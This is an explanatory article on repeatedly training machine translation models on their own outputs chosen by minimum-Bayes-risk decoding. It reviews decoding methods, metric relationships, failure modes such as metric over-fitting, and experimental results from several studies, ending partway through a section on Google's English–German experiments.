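# Repeated self-training of translation models on outputs chosen by minimum-Bayes-risk decoding: when further rounds stop helping

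## How a translation model is trained on its own chosen outputs

Minimum-Bayes-risk self-training is a method for improving a machine translation model by training it on its own translations. The model translates each sentence many times, uses a quality metric to select the version that agrees best with the others, and trains on the selected translations. Several groups have repeated the procedure with the improved model, and the second round sometimes helped and sometimes made the model worse. Understanding why requires knowing how a translation model ranks translations, how the selection works, and how similar the metrics used to evaluate the results are to the metric used for selection.

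### How a model ranks translations

A neural translation model writes a translation one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the network takes in the source sentence and the tokens written so far, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. One special token ends the sentence. The probability of a complete translation is the product of these step-by-step probabilities, which Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, write as a sum of logarithms:

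$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_{j=1}^{J} \log P(y_j \mid y_1, \dots, y_{j-1}, x)$$

Here x is the source sentence, y the translation, y_j its j-th token and J its length. Training raises the probability of the human translations in the training data. Decoding then uses the model's probabilities to produce a single translation, and it can be done in several ways.

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step and never revises earlier choices. Beam search keeps a few partial translations, often four or five, extends each by every possible token, and again keeps the most probable few. A translation that starts with less probable tokens can therefore still be chosen if later tokens make it more probable overall. Both methods try to find the most probable translation, but neither is certain to find it, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10^90 sequences of up to 20 tokens.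 Sampling instead draws each token at random, in proportion to its probability, so a hundred runs can give a hundred different translations, with the probable ones appearing more often. Epsilon sampling, a variant that matters later, first discards every token below a small probability threshold.

Searching for a model's most probable translation can give worse results than an approximate search. Stahlberg and Byrne tested an algorithm that always finds the most probable translation on 2,169 English–German sentences. For 51.8% of them, that translation was empty, meaning the model ended the sentence before writing a word. This exact search scored 2.1 on BLEU, which measures word overlap with a human translation, against 29.3 for greedy decoding and 30.3 for beam search with a beam of ten. Beam search did well partly because it missed the most probable translation for 57.7% of the sentences.

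An empty translation can be more probable than a full one partly because each added token lowers the total probability. A translation of 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.8, has a total probability of about 0.012, so an empty translation is more probable if the end token has a probability of 0.02 at the first step. Training also matters. *Digging Errors in NMT*, a 2021 study of model errors, found that empty translations nearly vanish if one adds machine-made sentence pairs to the training data or drops label smoothing, a technique that holds back a little probability from the correct token. But it also found that the models still ranked their most probable translations about as well as chance would.

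Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, offer what I take to be the more general explanation.

They drew 1,000 samples per sentence from their models and added up the probabilities of the distinct translations. On English–German news text, in both directions, the total averaged between 6.9% and 9.1%, and for 46.7% of the English-to-German sentences, all 1,000 samples were different. The model spreads its probability over so many translations that the most probable one leads by very little and is close to arbitrary. When the empty translation appeared among a sentence's samples, it did so about once in a thousand.

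Human translations also do badly under this ranking. *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* (Freitag, Grangier and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a German sentence about an outbreak that came "mit Ansage", meaning predictably. Beam search produced the literal "with announcement", which had a log-probability of −2.82. A human translator's "predictably" had −18.1. If those are natural logarithms, as is usual, the model gave the wrong translation about four million times the probability of the right one.

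### Choosing by agreement

Eikema and Aziz concluded that decoding should draw on the whole spread of translations, and recommended minimum-Bayes-risk (MBR) decoding, a rule that researchers had already used in older, statistical translation systems. The model generates a set of candidates. A utility metric, normally a tool for comparing a translation with a human reference, then compares each candidate with the others as if they were references, and the candidate with the highest average score wins:

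$$h^{\text{MBR}} = \arg\max_{h \in H} \frac{1}{|H|} \sum_{r \in H} u(h, r)$$

H is the set of candidates, and u(h, r) is the metric's score for candidate h with candidate r as the reference. In an example with three candidates, A, B and C, the metric scores A and B 0.8 against each other, A and C 0.5, and B and C 0.6. Any candidate scores 1 against itself.

| Candidate | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
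|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.77 |
| B | 0.8 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.80 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.70 |

B is chosen, even if the model gave A the highest probability. Leaving out each candidate's comparison with itself would lower all three averages without changing their order. For simplicity, the example assumes that A against B scores the same as B against A. *Noisy-Channel Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) points out that this fails for common metrics such as BLEU and COMET.

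Probability still affects the choice, because sampling puts more probable translations into the set more often, but it is no longer the only factor. Eikema and Aziz (2021) note in *Sampling-Based Approximations to Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* that searching for the most probable translation is a special case of MBR decoding, with a metric that gives 1 for an exact match and 0 for anything else. With a metric that gives credit for near matches, similar translations raise each other's scores.

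Human readers prefer the translations chosen by MBR decoding to those from beam search when the model and the metric are both good. Freitag and colleagues drew 1,000 samples per sentence and chose among them with the learned metric BLEURT. Professional translators gave the chosen translations a lower error score than beam search output, 1.66 against 2.03. With a smaller and weaker model, the result reversed, and human ratings on a scale from 0 to 6 fell from 4.31 for beam search to 3.55 for MBR decoding. This matters when a model supplies its own training data, because agreement among poor candidates is weak evidence that a translation is good.

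Quality-estimation (QE) reranking is the main alternative. It uses a metric that needs no reference at all, scores each candidate against the source sentence s, and takes the highest:

$$h^{\text{QE}} = \arg\max_{h \in H} u(h, s)$$

QE reranking is attractive because it takes much less computation than MBR decoding. Under either method, the time to generate candidates grows in proportion to their number. But MBR decoding compares every candidate with every other, so the number of scores grows with the square of the number of candidates. For 256 candidates, MBR decoding needs 65,536 scores and QE reranking needs 256. In *MBR and QE Finetuning*, Finkelstein, Naskar and colleagues (2023) measured about 7.65 minutes of scoring per sentence for MBR decoding on one of Google's TPU chips, and about 4.2 seconds for QE reranking on an older chip. The two methods used different metrics, so not all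 of that gap comes from the number of comparisons.

Scoring each candidate against a small set of samples reduces the computation in MBR decoding. Eikema and Aziz scored 1,005 candidates against 100 samples each, which took 100,500 comparisons, and got better translations than from comparing 405 candidates with one another, which takes 164,025. With COMET, one can also encode each sentence once and repeat only the fast final step for every pair, as Amrhein and Sennrich (2022) did in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*.

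QE reranking is faster than MBR decoding but lacks one of its safeguards. A candidate unrelated to the source will differ from most of the others, so MBR decoding gives it a low score. QE reranking relies on the metric alone to catch such a candidate. When Freitag and colleagues reranked plain samples with two COMET-based QE metrics, some of the winners were unrelated to the source, and human raters put both sets of picks below beam search. Finkelstein and colleagues got better results with a newer metric and epsilon sampling. Professional translators gave their reranked translations an error score of 1.289, against 1.422 for beam search. Epsilon sampling keeps many of the worst candidates out of the set, which may partly explain why the two studies' results differ.

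### The metrics and their family ties

BLEU counts the sequences of one to four words that a translation shares with a human reference, and penalises translations that are too short. chrF counts shared sequences of characters instead. Neither metric is trained on human ratings or can detect a good paraphrase.

The other metrics in these experiments are neural networks trained to predict human ratings, mostly from WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation. The two main kinds of rating are direct assessment, in which an annotator gives a translation one score on a continuous scale, and Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), in which annotators mark individual errors by type and severity. In both Google studies above, professional translators did the MQM annotation, and a major error counted 5 points, a minor one 1 and a minor punctuation error 0.1, so lower scores are better. MQM is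 the most direct measure of quality used here, but it is slow and expensive, so most of the evidence on repeated self-training comes from automatic scores.

COMET (Rei, Stewart and colleagues, 2020) takes in the source, the translation and a reference. Scores from its 2020 and 2022 versions, COMET20 and COMET22, are not comparable with each other. BLEURT takes in the translation and the reference but not the source. UniTE uses the same three texts as COMET but has a different architecture. CometKiwi (Rei, Treviso and colleagues, 2022) uses only the source and the translation, which makes it a QE metric. MetricX is Google's family of metrics and has both reference-based and QE versions. The *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) still used versions of CometKiwi, MetricX and COMET, alongside language models as judges.

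A held-out metric is used to evaluate the model but not to choose its training data. It is useful only to the extent that it is independent of the metric that chose the data, and many of these metrics are closely related. Finkelstein and colleagues warn that BLEURT and COMET20 were trained on the same human ratings, as were two versions of MetricX. CometKiwi builds on COMET's framework, and its first stage of training used WMT ratings from 2017 to 2019 and a training objective borrowed from UniTE. The closest pair is probably COMET22's direct-assessment model and UniTE-DA. According to Unbabel's *wmt22 unite da* page, the company built UniTE-DA with the same data and training settings as the COMET22 model.

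So the same change in score can mean different things on different metrics. If a model trained on COMET's choices also improves on UniTE-DA, that is weak evidence of better translation, because the two metrics are likely to share blind spots. A drop on UniTE-DA, however, probably means something has gone wrong. BLEU and chrF share no training data with the learned metrics, but a drop in them is only weak evidence of worse translation. In Freitag and colleagues' study, professional translators rated the outputs chosen with BLEURT above those from beam search, even though the BLEURT outputs had a lower BLEU score (25.4 versus 34.3).

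### The loop

MBR decoding is too slow for everyday translation. Self-training moves the expense to the training stage: the model learns to produce directly the kind of translation that MBR decoding would have picked, and afterwards translates with ordinary beam search or greedy decoding. One round goes like this:

1. Take a trained model and a set of source sentences, with or without human translations.
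2. Generate many candidates for each sentence with the model.
3. Choose one candidate per sentence by MBR decoding.
4. Train the model on the source sentences paired with the chosen candidates.

The next round starts from step 2 with the new model. Step 3 can use QE reranking instead of MBR decoding. The candidates can also come from an external teacher, a different and usually stronger model, but then the process is no longer self-training.

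Self-training on MBR outputs depends on the selection gain, the amount by which the chosen outputs are better than the model's ordinary output. Finkelstein and colleagues' English–German model scored 57.79 on COMET20 with beam search and 59.35 with MBR decoding, a gain of 1.56 points. Without such a gain, the model would be training on translations no better than those it already produces. A further round makes sense only if the improved model's candidates still include translations better than its ordinary output.

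Experiments carry out these steps differently, which makes their results hard to compare. Guttmann, Pokrywka and colleagues (2024), in *Chasing COMET*, generated 50 candidates per sentence by beam search and chose among them with COMET. Finkelstein and colleagues drew 256 by epsilon sampling and chose with BLEURT. Beam search gives a small set of good candidates, while sampling gives a more varied set that usually has to be larger.

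The source sentences can be new or old. For Czech–Ukrainian, Guttmann and colleagues retranslated the source side of the model's original training data, about 8 million sentences. For English–German, they added about 2 million biomedical sentences, without using any translations of them, and reused the same sentences in the second round. Reuse probably has a drawback, because the model has already trained on a chosen translation of each sentence and its next candidates may all be similar to that translation. New sentences avoid this, but some of the improvement may then come from the new text rather than the extra round.

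Each round of training can continue from an earlier round or restart from the original model. Guttmann and colleagues continued from the best version of the model so far, as measured by COMET on a validation set. In one setup they also restored the state of the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the network's weights, so that training continued as if only the data had changed. If each round instead restarts from the original model and trains it on the newest chosen outputs, learned faults can pass between rounds only through the data. A model that continues from an earlier round also keeps them in its weights.

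Human translations can be kept in the training data or removed. In the Czech–Ukrainian experiment, the model's chosen outputs replaced them. In some of their runs, Finkelstein and colleagues trained on human translations first and then on the model's chosen outputs, rather than mixing the two in every round. Keeping human translations could limit how far the model drifts over repeated rounds. Researchers use mathematical models of the loop to study, among other questions, how strong this effect can be.

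### Three ways for the loop to fail

Metric over-fitting means that the utility metric's score rises while translation quality does not. Every learned metric makes errors, and a loop that keeps picking the top-scoring candidate will pick some candidates because the metric wrongly scores them highly. For example, Amrhein and Sennrich used COMET for MBR decoding and found that early COMET models were not sensitive enough to wrong numbers and names. A sign of over-fitting is that the utility metric keeps rising while held-out metrics fall. Guttmann and colleagues ended the loop when metrics other than COMET began to drop. For the biomedical model, they also checked whether it improved on medical text but got worse on general text, which would suggest over-fitting to the subject matter.

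Loss of diversity means that the candidates become so alike that choosing among them changes little. Suppose that after some rounds the three candidates above score 0.98 (A and B), 0.97 (A and C) and 0.98 (B and C). B still wins, but its lead over the lowest average has shrunk from 0.10 to about 0.003, and training on B teaches the model almost nothing. As diversity falls, both the spread of candidate scores and the selection gain shrink. On its own, this should lead to a plateau rather than a decline. Candidates also become alike when a model settles on good translations, so a narrow spread doesn't show whether the translations are good or bad.

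Error reinforcement happens when the chosen output contains a mistake common among the candidates, and the model learns to make that mistake more often. Suppose the candidates have their original scores, but A and B both get a person's name wrong while C gets it right. C agrees least with the others, so it isn't chosen, and the model trains on the wrong name. In the next round, the correct name may not appear among the candidates at all.

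How bad this gets depends on how common the mistake was initially. Müller and Sennrich (2021), in *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation*, added untranslated copies of source sentences to the training data. When copies made up around 10% of the data, beam search returned copies about half the time and MBR decoding less than 10% of the time, because copies were too unlike the other candidates to be chosen. For the same reason, a mistake that most candidates share is likely to be kept. Müller and Sennrich also found that MBR decoding used common words too often and rare ones too seldom, a bias that repeated self-training could strengthen with every round. However, their metrics measured surface overlap, and the outputs chosen with BLEURT in Freitag and colleagues' study had less probable wording instead, so the bias may be weaker with learned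 metrics.

Error reinforcement appears as a particular mistake that becomes more frequent from one round to the next. Average scores can easily hide it. If a model gets a few more names wrong while its sentences become smoother, most metrics may well go up. If the utility metric does not detect wrong names, the same mistake is also a case of metric over-fitting. Finding error reinforcement requires counting the errors of each type after every round, by hand or with a program.

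## Three rounds in Czech–Ukrainian and two in English–German

Guttmann and colleagues ran the most direct test so far of repeated MBR self-training in translation. They trained a Czech–Ukrainian model for three rounds and an English–German model for two, scoring each with seven automatic metrics after every round. The first round helped both models. In Czech–Ukrainian, the second round added a little, and the third raised COMET, the utility metric, while most other metrics fell. In English–German, the second round did not raise even COMET on three of the four test sets.

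### Design and stopping rule

All the models were Transformer-big, a standard encoder–decoder network much smaller than current large language models. Beam search produced 50 candidates for each source sentence, and minimum-Bayes-risk decoding selected among them using COMET22 as the metric.

Guttmann and colleagues chose 50 candidates after a preliminary test of between 10 and 500, using beam search and top-k sampling, which draws each token from the k most probable ones (here ten). With beam search, the learned metrics rose quickly at first and then slowly as the number of candidates grew, while BLEU and chrF got worse. So a trade-off between COMET and word overlap appears in a single selection, before any self-training. Beam search gave steadier results across metrics than sampling, but its candidates are less varied, which may have left less to choose from in later rounds.

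Each round continued from the checkpoint (a saved state of the model) with the best COMET score on the validation set. COMET was therefore used to choose the translations, to decide when to stop training within a round, and to pick the model that started the next one, so its peculiarities could affect the model at each of these steps.

The rounds required a lot of computation. With 50 candidates, MBR decoding makes 2,500 comparisons per sentence, so one pass over 8 million Czech sentences takes about 20 billion comparisons. The third round needed as many comparisons as the first.

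Guttmann and colleagues stopped training when metrics other than COMET fell or, in English–German, when only biomedical text improved and general text got worse. Either rule makes the last round almost certain to be a bad one. The experiments therefore show roughly where the decline started, but not whether it would have continued or levelled off with another round.

### Czech–Ukrainian: COMET rose for three rounds

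The Czech–Ukrainian model trained on its own retranslations of the 8 million Czech sentences in its original training data, with no new text.

Guttmann and colleagues tried three versions of the first round, starting from a baseline that scored 0.8721 COMET on the WMT22 test set. Fine-tuning with a low learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ raised the score to 0.8803, and fine-tuning with the baseline's rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ raised it to 0.8844. The third version restored the optimiser's state and continued the original training with the new data, reaching 0.8852. They repeated only this third version.

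The table gives all the scores. An asterisk marks a statistically significant improvement over the row above. Guttmann and colleagues marked significance only for COMET, BLEURT and chrF.

| Test set | Round | COMET | CometKiwi | UniTE | UniTE-DA | BLEURT | chrF | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT22 | Baseline | 0.8721 | 0.8046 | 0.3744 | 0.8795 | 0.7498 | 58.4 | 31.1 |
| WMT22 | 1 | 0.8852* | 0.8162 | 0.4236 | 0.8890 | 0.7639* | 60.0* | 33.0 |
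| WMT22 | 2 | 0.8885* | 0.8183 | 0.4349 | 0.8900 | 0.7641 | 60.3* | 32.6 |
| WMT22 | 3 | 0.8896 | 0.8174 | 0.4312 | 0.8887 | 0.7578 | 60.1 | 31.9 |
| FLORES-200 | Baseline | 0.8779 | 0.8449 | 0.4441 | 0.9017 | 0.7466 | 52.0 | 22.2 |
| FLORES-200 | 1 | 0.8864* | 0.8540 | 0.4824 | 0.9086 | 0.7557* | 52.7* | 22.8 |
| FLORES-200 | 2 | 0.8888* | 0.8557 | 0.4882 | 0.9099 | 0.7567 | 52.8 | 22.6 |
| FLORES-200 | 3 | 0.8901 | 0.8562 | 0.4873 | 0.9097 | 0.7557 | 52.6 | 22.3 |

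The pattern is easier to see in the change that each round made:

| Metric | WMT22, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | FLORES-200, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMET | +0.0131 | +0.0033 | +0.0011 | +0.0085 | +0.0024 | +0.0013 |
| CometKiwi | +0.0116 | +0.0021 | −0.0009 | +0.0091 | +0.0017 | +0.0005 |
| UniTE | +0.0492 | +0.0113 | −0.0037 | +0.0383 | +0.0058 | −0.0009 |
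| UniTE-DA | +0.0095 | +0.0010 | −0.0013 | +0.0069 | +0.0013 | −0.0002 |
| BLEURT | +0.0141 | +0.0002 | −0.0063 | +0.0091 | +0.0010 | −0.0010 |
| chrF | +1.6 | +0.3 | −0.2 | +0.7 | +0.1 | −0.2 |
| BLEU | +1.9 | −0.4 | −0.7 | +0.6 | −0.2 | −0.3 |

Round one produced three quarters of the total COMET gain on WMT22, round two 19% and round three 6%. Three rounds are a poor basis for extrapolation, but if the gains had kept shrinking at the rate of the last step, all further rounds together would have added only about 0.0006 on WMT22 and 0.0015 on FLORES-200, even though COMET was also the utility metric used to choose the training outputs.

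In Czech–Ukrainian, the first round may also have helped by replacing mismatched sentence pairs, a gain that later rounds could not repeat. Guttmann and colleagues filtered their English–German data with Bicleaner-AI, a tool that estimates whether two sentences are translations of each other. No open-source version existed for Czech–Ukrainian, so they used simpler filters, such as limits on sentence length, and some mismatched pairs probably survived. Retranslation would have replaced the target side of each with a translation that at least belonged to its source. The experiment had no control model trained on ordinary beam search output, so we cannot tell how much of the first round's gain came from this clean-up and how much from selecting translations with COMET.

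### Whether the second and third rounds changed quality

Guttmann and colleagues tested significance with paired bootstrap resampling, which draws 1,000 new test sets at random from the sentences of the original and checks how consistently one model beats the other. In round two, COMET improved significantly on both test sets, chrF only on WMT22, and BLEURT on neither. In round three, none of the improvements was significant, including COMET's. The test was used to confirm improvements, so a missing asterisk next to a loss doesn't show that the loss was due to chance. The test also accounts only for variation in the choice of test sentences. Retraining with different random choices could also shift the scores, and Guttmann and colleagues report one run per setting.

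BLEU peaked after round one on both test sets. The paper's main results omit BLEU and report three other metrics, all of which improved in the second round. The BLEU scores are in the appendix, where Guttmann and colleagues note the decline for FLORES-200. Read literally, their stopping rule would have ended the loop after round two.

I don't think the BLEU drop in round two matters much. Freitag and colleagues found that professional translators can prefer outputs chosen with a learned metric even when those outputs have lower BLEU, and chrF rose in the same round. Ukrainian changes its word endings a lot, which could explain the difference. When a word has the right stem but a different ending from the reference, BLEU doesn't count it as a match, but chrF still matches most of its characters. The second round was probably a small improvement. CometKiwi and both versions of UniTE also rose,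 but they are related to COMET, so they add little independent support.

Round three looks worse. On WMT22, the BLEURT score fell by 0.0063, nearly half of its round-one gain, and both BLEURT and UniTE-DA finished below their round-one scores. UniTE-DA is probably COMET22's closest relative among these metrics, so its score would be expected to rise with COMET22's. Its fall suggests that the translation model had started to exploit quirks particular to COMET22, beyond the blind spots that the two metrics share, but the evidence is weak because the fall was only 0.0013 and there was no significance test.

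In round three, the CometKiwi score fell on WMT22 but rose on FLORES-200, and the BLEURT score fell about six times as much on WMT22 as on FLORES-200. FLORES-200 also supplied the validation data, and each round kept the checkpoint with the highest COMET score on that data. This probably inflated the FLORES-200 results, especially on metrics related to COMET, so WMT22 is the more reliable test set.

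Guttmann and colleagues attribute the third round's result to metric over-fitting. The scores are consistent with this, since COMET rose on both test sets while BLEURT, UniTE, chrF and BLEU fell. However, the rise in COMET was not significant, which weakens the case.

Error reinforcement could produce nearly the same table if a mistake became more common each round and BLEURT penalised it but COMET didn't. The remedy might then differ, because adding a second metric to the selection helps only if that metric catches the mistake. The shrinking COMET gains are consistent with loss of diversity. Guttmann and colleagues didn't report how much the 50 candidates differed in each round or count errors by type, so we don't know how much each cause contributed.

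### English–German: the second round stalled

The English–German experiment imitated a common problem, in which a good general model has to translate specialised text and most of the available specialised text has no translation. The baseline had trained on about 400 million general sentence pairs, counted after filtering. Guttmann and colleagues fine-tuned it on 1 million biomedical pairs mixed with 1 million general ones to produce the starting model for self-training. Both rounds used the same 2 million other English biomedical sentences.

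They also trained a comparison model from the same starting model, using one round of MBR self-training on 2 million general sentences sampled from the baseline's training data.

Khresmoi and Medline are biomedical test sets. FLORES-200 is general text, and so, apparently, is the set that Guttmann and colleagues call Statmt.

| Test set | Metric | Starting model | Biomedical, round 1 | Biomedical, round 2 | General, one round |
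|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khresmoi | COMET | 0.8682 | 0.8728 | 0.8727 | 0.8720 |
| Khresmoi | BLEURT | 0.7749 | 0.7792 | 0.7791 | 0.7799 |
| Medline | COMET | 0.8525 | 0.8540 | 0.8543 | 0.8547 |
| Medline | BLEURT | 0.7541 | 0.7530 | 0.7535 | 0.7542 |
| FLORES-200 | COMET | 0.8756 | 0.8787 | 0.8766 | 0.8813 |
| FLORES-200 | BLEURT | 0.7744 | 0.7766 | 0.7748 | 0.7784 |
| Statmt | COMET | 0.8427 | 0.8468 | 0.8460 | 0.8629 |
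| Statmt | BLEURT | 0.7107 | 0.7132 | 0.7119 | 0.7202 |

Round one raised COMET by 0.0015 to 0.0046 on all four sets. These gains are much smaller than those in Czech–Ukrainian, and BLEURT fell slightly on Medline.

The effect of round two depended on the subject matter. All seven metrics rose slightly on Medline, barely moved on Khresmoi, and fell on FLORES-200 and Statmt. On FLORES-200, the COMET score lost about two thirds of its round-one gain and was no longer significantly better than the starting model's. Guttmann and colleagues compared each English–German model with the starting model, not with the previous round, so they did not test whether the changes from round one to round two were significant. A difference of 0.0001 on Khresmoi or 0.0003 on Medline is best treated as no change.

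Metric over-fitting, the explanation for Czech–Ukrainian, doesn't fit these numbers. A model that is learning to exploit COMET's errors should at least score higher on COMET, but here COMET stayed flat on Khresmoi and fell with the other metrics on general text. It is also unlikely that the over-fitting was limited to the 2 million training sentences, because Khresmoi is biomedical text too and some of the rise should have appeared there.

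Over-specialisation better explains why the model got worse at general text while holding steady on biomedical text. It had now trained twice on the same biomedical sentences, with no general text mixed in. Guttmann and colleagues had designed their stopping rule to detect such over-specialisation.

Loss of diversity may explain why biomedical text didn't improve either, because the model had already learned a chosen translation for each of the 2 million sentences. We could check this against the selection gain in round two, but Guttmann and colleagues don't report it.

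Reusing the source sentences can't fully explain the English–German result, because the Czech–Ukrainian model also retranslated the same sentences each round and still gained in round two. However, it had four times as many sentences, and its baseline was trained on far less data, which probably left more room for improvement.

The choice of source sentences seems to have mattered more than the extra round. The comparison model, trained for a single round on general sentences, beat the two-round biomedical model on every metric on FLORES-200 and Statmt and roughly matched it on the biomedical sets. So most of the first-round gain on medical text did not depend on training with medical sentences. The model seems to have learned a more general skill, producing with ordinary decoding the kind of translation that COMET-based selection would pick.

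The general-domain model's COMET score on Statmt needs caution. It rose by 0.0202 over the starting model, while UniTE-DA rose by 0.0078 and CometKiwi by 0.0077. No other English–German result shows such a gap between COMET and related metrics. The gap could reflect over-fitting to COMET in a single round or an error in the table. The model still leads on the other six metrics. The natural next experiment would have been a second round on general sentences or on new biomedical ones.

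### Did the learning rate change between rounds?

The stall could also be partly due to a change in learning rate between the first and second rounds. It is unclear whether both rounds used the same rate, because the paper gives 1 × 10⁻⁷ for "fine-tuning the Mix-tune model", which is the starting model, and 5 × 10⁻⁶ for all other fine-tuning.

If the phrase refers to the step that produced the starting model, both rounds of self-training used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶. If it refers to training that began from the starting model, round one used 1 × 10⁻⁷ and round two used a rate 50 times higher. That increase alone could have damaged the model's general translation.

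The first reading is more likely. Guttmann and colleagues also ran one round of biomedical self-training directly from the baseline. Under either reading, that run used the higher learning rate. It gained 0.0058 COMET on Khresmoi, compared with 0.0046 for round one from the starting model. Such similar gains would be surprising if the learning rates differed 50-fold, though they don't rule that out.

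The rates certainly differed between the two language pairs. The Czech–Ukrainian rounds continued the baseline's schedule, which rose to 2 × 10⁻⁴ over 8,000 updates and then fell with the square root of the number of updates. If the decay started at the end of that warm-up, the rate after n updates was

$$2 \times 10^{-4} \times \sqrt{\frac{8000}{n}}$$

and it would have taken 12.8 million updates to fall to 5 × 10⁻⁶. No one would train a model of this size for that long on 8 million sentence pairs. The Czech–Ukrainian rounds therefore almost certainly took larger steps than the English–German ones. This matters, because in the first Czech–Ukrainian round the low rate produced only 63% of the COMET gain on WMT22 that continued training did.

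Small steps may have contributed to the English–German stall on biomedical text, but they don't explain the losses on FLORES-200 well, since the model evidently changed enough to get worse.

### What the experiments leave open

Nobody rated the translations by hand. This is the most serious gap, because the question in round three of Czech–Ukrainian is whether COMET or the other metrics better reflect quality. MQM annotation of a few hundred WMT22 sentences after each round would help answer this far more than another automatic metric, and would also show whether particular kinds of error were becoming more common.

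Three rounds in one language pair and two in another can't establish a general stopping point either. A third pair, English–Hausa, had only one round with each of two utility metrics. Both repeated experiments also reused their source sentences in every round, so they don't show what happens when each round uses new text. The results support only the narrower conclusion that, with beam search candidates, COMET as the only utility metric and the same source sentences throughout, the first round brought most of the benefit and there was little reason to go past the second.

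### Later translation systems mostly stop at one round

As of December 2026, no later translation study appears to have run several rounds of MBR self-training, with large language models or smaller ones. The closest is Huawei's entry in the WMT24 chat translation task, which covers conversations between customers and service staff in English and German. In *Exploring the traditional NMT model and Large Language Model for chat translation*, Yang, Shang and colleagues (2024) credit "iterative self-training" with their best results, but only one of their self-training steps used MBR decoding.

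They further trained their own 2022 chat model on chat data. One step was ordinary self-training on beam search output, which they also combined with back-translation. Back-translation creates new training pairs by translating target-language text into the source language. They then translated the same text with ten models, selected from the ten outputs using MBR decoding with COMET, and trained on the selected translations in a final step. The table gives COMET scores on the validation set, multiplied by 100.

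| System | English to German | German to English |
|---|---|---|
| Chat-adapted model | 90.06 | 91.42 |
| With ordinary self-training | 91.23 | 91.40 |
| With self-training and back-translation | 91.23 | 91.53 |
| MBR choices among ten models' outputs | 91.75 | 90.87 |
| With training on the MBR choices | 91.91 | 91.86 |

In German-to-English, the MBR choices scored 0.66 points below the best earlier model, yet the model trained on them scored 0.33 points above it. Yang and colleagues attribute the improvement to knowledge distillation, in which one model learns the strengths of several. That makes their method closer to learning from external teachers than to self-training, so the result provides little evidence about how much a model can gain from repeated rounds of training on its own candidates.

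For the competition, the ten-model procedure translated the source side of the test set, and the final model trained on the results. It had therefore seen the test sentences during training, though without human translations of them. The entry came first on COMET with 93.4, ahead of 92.9 for the runner-up, and led by 7.8 points on BLEU and 5 on chrF. Over-fitting to COMET would not produce such leads on BLEU and chrF. Yang and colleagues report no second MBR round.

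Large language models have had one round of the same kind of training. *Introducing the NewsPaLM MBR and QE Dataset* (2024) reports that fine-tuning Google's PaLM-2 Bison on its own MBR outputs worked better than prompting the same model with a few examples. *Tower+* (2025) describes a family of multilingual models that went through a single stage of preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of a better and a worse output. For part of the translation data, MBR decoding with COMET22 picked both outputs in each pair.

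Yin, Deguchi and colleagues (2025), a team from the University of Tsukuba and the Japanese company NTT, used external teachers in *NTTSU at WMT2025 General Translation Task*. They had two 32-billion-parameter models translate 20,000 sentences, using COMET-based MBR decoding with 64 candidates per sentence, and added beam search translations from the 14-billion-parameter model they were training. They then used MetricX to choose the best and worst of the three translations of each sentence as the preferred and rejected examples. Their Japanese–Chinese model had a second stage of preference training, which instead targeted how completely the translation covered the words of the source.

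Yin and colleagues give an example of why that second objective was useful. Before preference training, the model's translation of one sentence scored 6.34 on MetricX, where lower is better. Preference training with MetricX improved the score to 4.99, but the new translation weakened "froth over", an expression of anger, to dissatisfaction and turned "anti" into a prohibition. The second stage corrected both mistakes, but the score worsened to 5.54. A loop that kept selecting with MetricX alone would be liable to choose the fluent but wrong version and train on it again. Yin and colleagues list their reliance on MetricX as a limitation.

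Other competition systems skip the training step and use the extra computation when they translate. One example is Huawei's entry in the WMT24 general task, described in *Choose the Final Translation from NMT and LLM hypotheses Using MBR Decoding* (Wu, Wei and colleagues, 2024). The University of Amsterdam's WMT26 entry, described in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026), skipped training and also replaced the metric. A language model, prompted for refinements, writes a series of candidates, and language models then compare them in pairs and vote for a winner.

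This is a sensible choice for a competition because a test set is small enough for slow decoding, so there is less need to train the benefit into a faster model. The conference programme in Machine Translate's *WMT26* lists well over a hundred papers. Several have MBR decoding or self-training in their titles, but none refers to repeated MBR self-training. Titles can leave out training details, so this is only weak evidence that nobody tried it.

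Two recent translation studies repeat a different kind of training cycle. *CycleDistill* (2025) applies cyclical distillation to translation with large language models. *Retrieve What Helps, Only When It Helps* (2026) alternates between training a translator by reinforcement learning and training a retriever, which looks up helpful reference text. From English to German, the first round raised the study's two main quality scores by 0.175 and 0.177, and the second added 0.000 and 0.002. From English to Chinese, the first of those scores rose by 0.073 and then by 0.001. The researchers settled on one round because a second meant repeating all the training for almost no gain. The method differs too much from MBR self-training to explain Guttmann and colleagues' results, but its gains shrank even faster than theirs.

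Later work on repeated training with outputs selected by MBR decoding has mainly addressed tasks other than translation. *Is Human Annotation Necessary?* (2026) applies the method to a model that marks errors in translations. *Better Instruction-Following Through Minimum Bayes Risk* (2024) applies it to general instruction following and uses new prompts in every round.

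## Google's English–German experiments: one round helped, a second did not

Finkelstein and colleagues at Google ran the control missing from Guttmann and colleagues' experiments, training on unselected beam search output. This made their English–German model slightly worse, while training on selected outputs made it better. A second round, which used QE reranking instead of MBR decoding, reversed most of the improvement from the first.

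### Design

The model had 375 million parameters and an architecture similar to Transformer-big, and was originally trained on 89.4 million sentences. Both selection methods used the same 256 sampled candidates per source sentence. MBR decoding scored them with BLEURT, and QE reranking scored them with MetricX-XXL-QE, a version of MetricX-XXL that uses the source sentence instead of a reference. Each method kept only one translation per source sentence for training, whereas ReST, a DeepMind method from the same year, keeps every sample above a quality threshold.

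The experiments used two sets of source sentences. One contained about 30,000 sentences of news text, with human translations, from the WMT test sets of 2009 to 2019. The other was a random sample of 200,000 English sentences, without translations, from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

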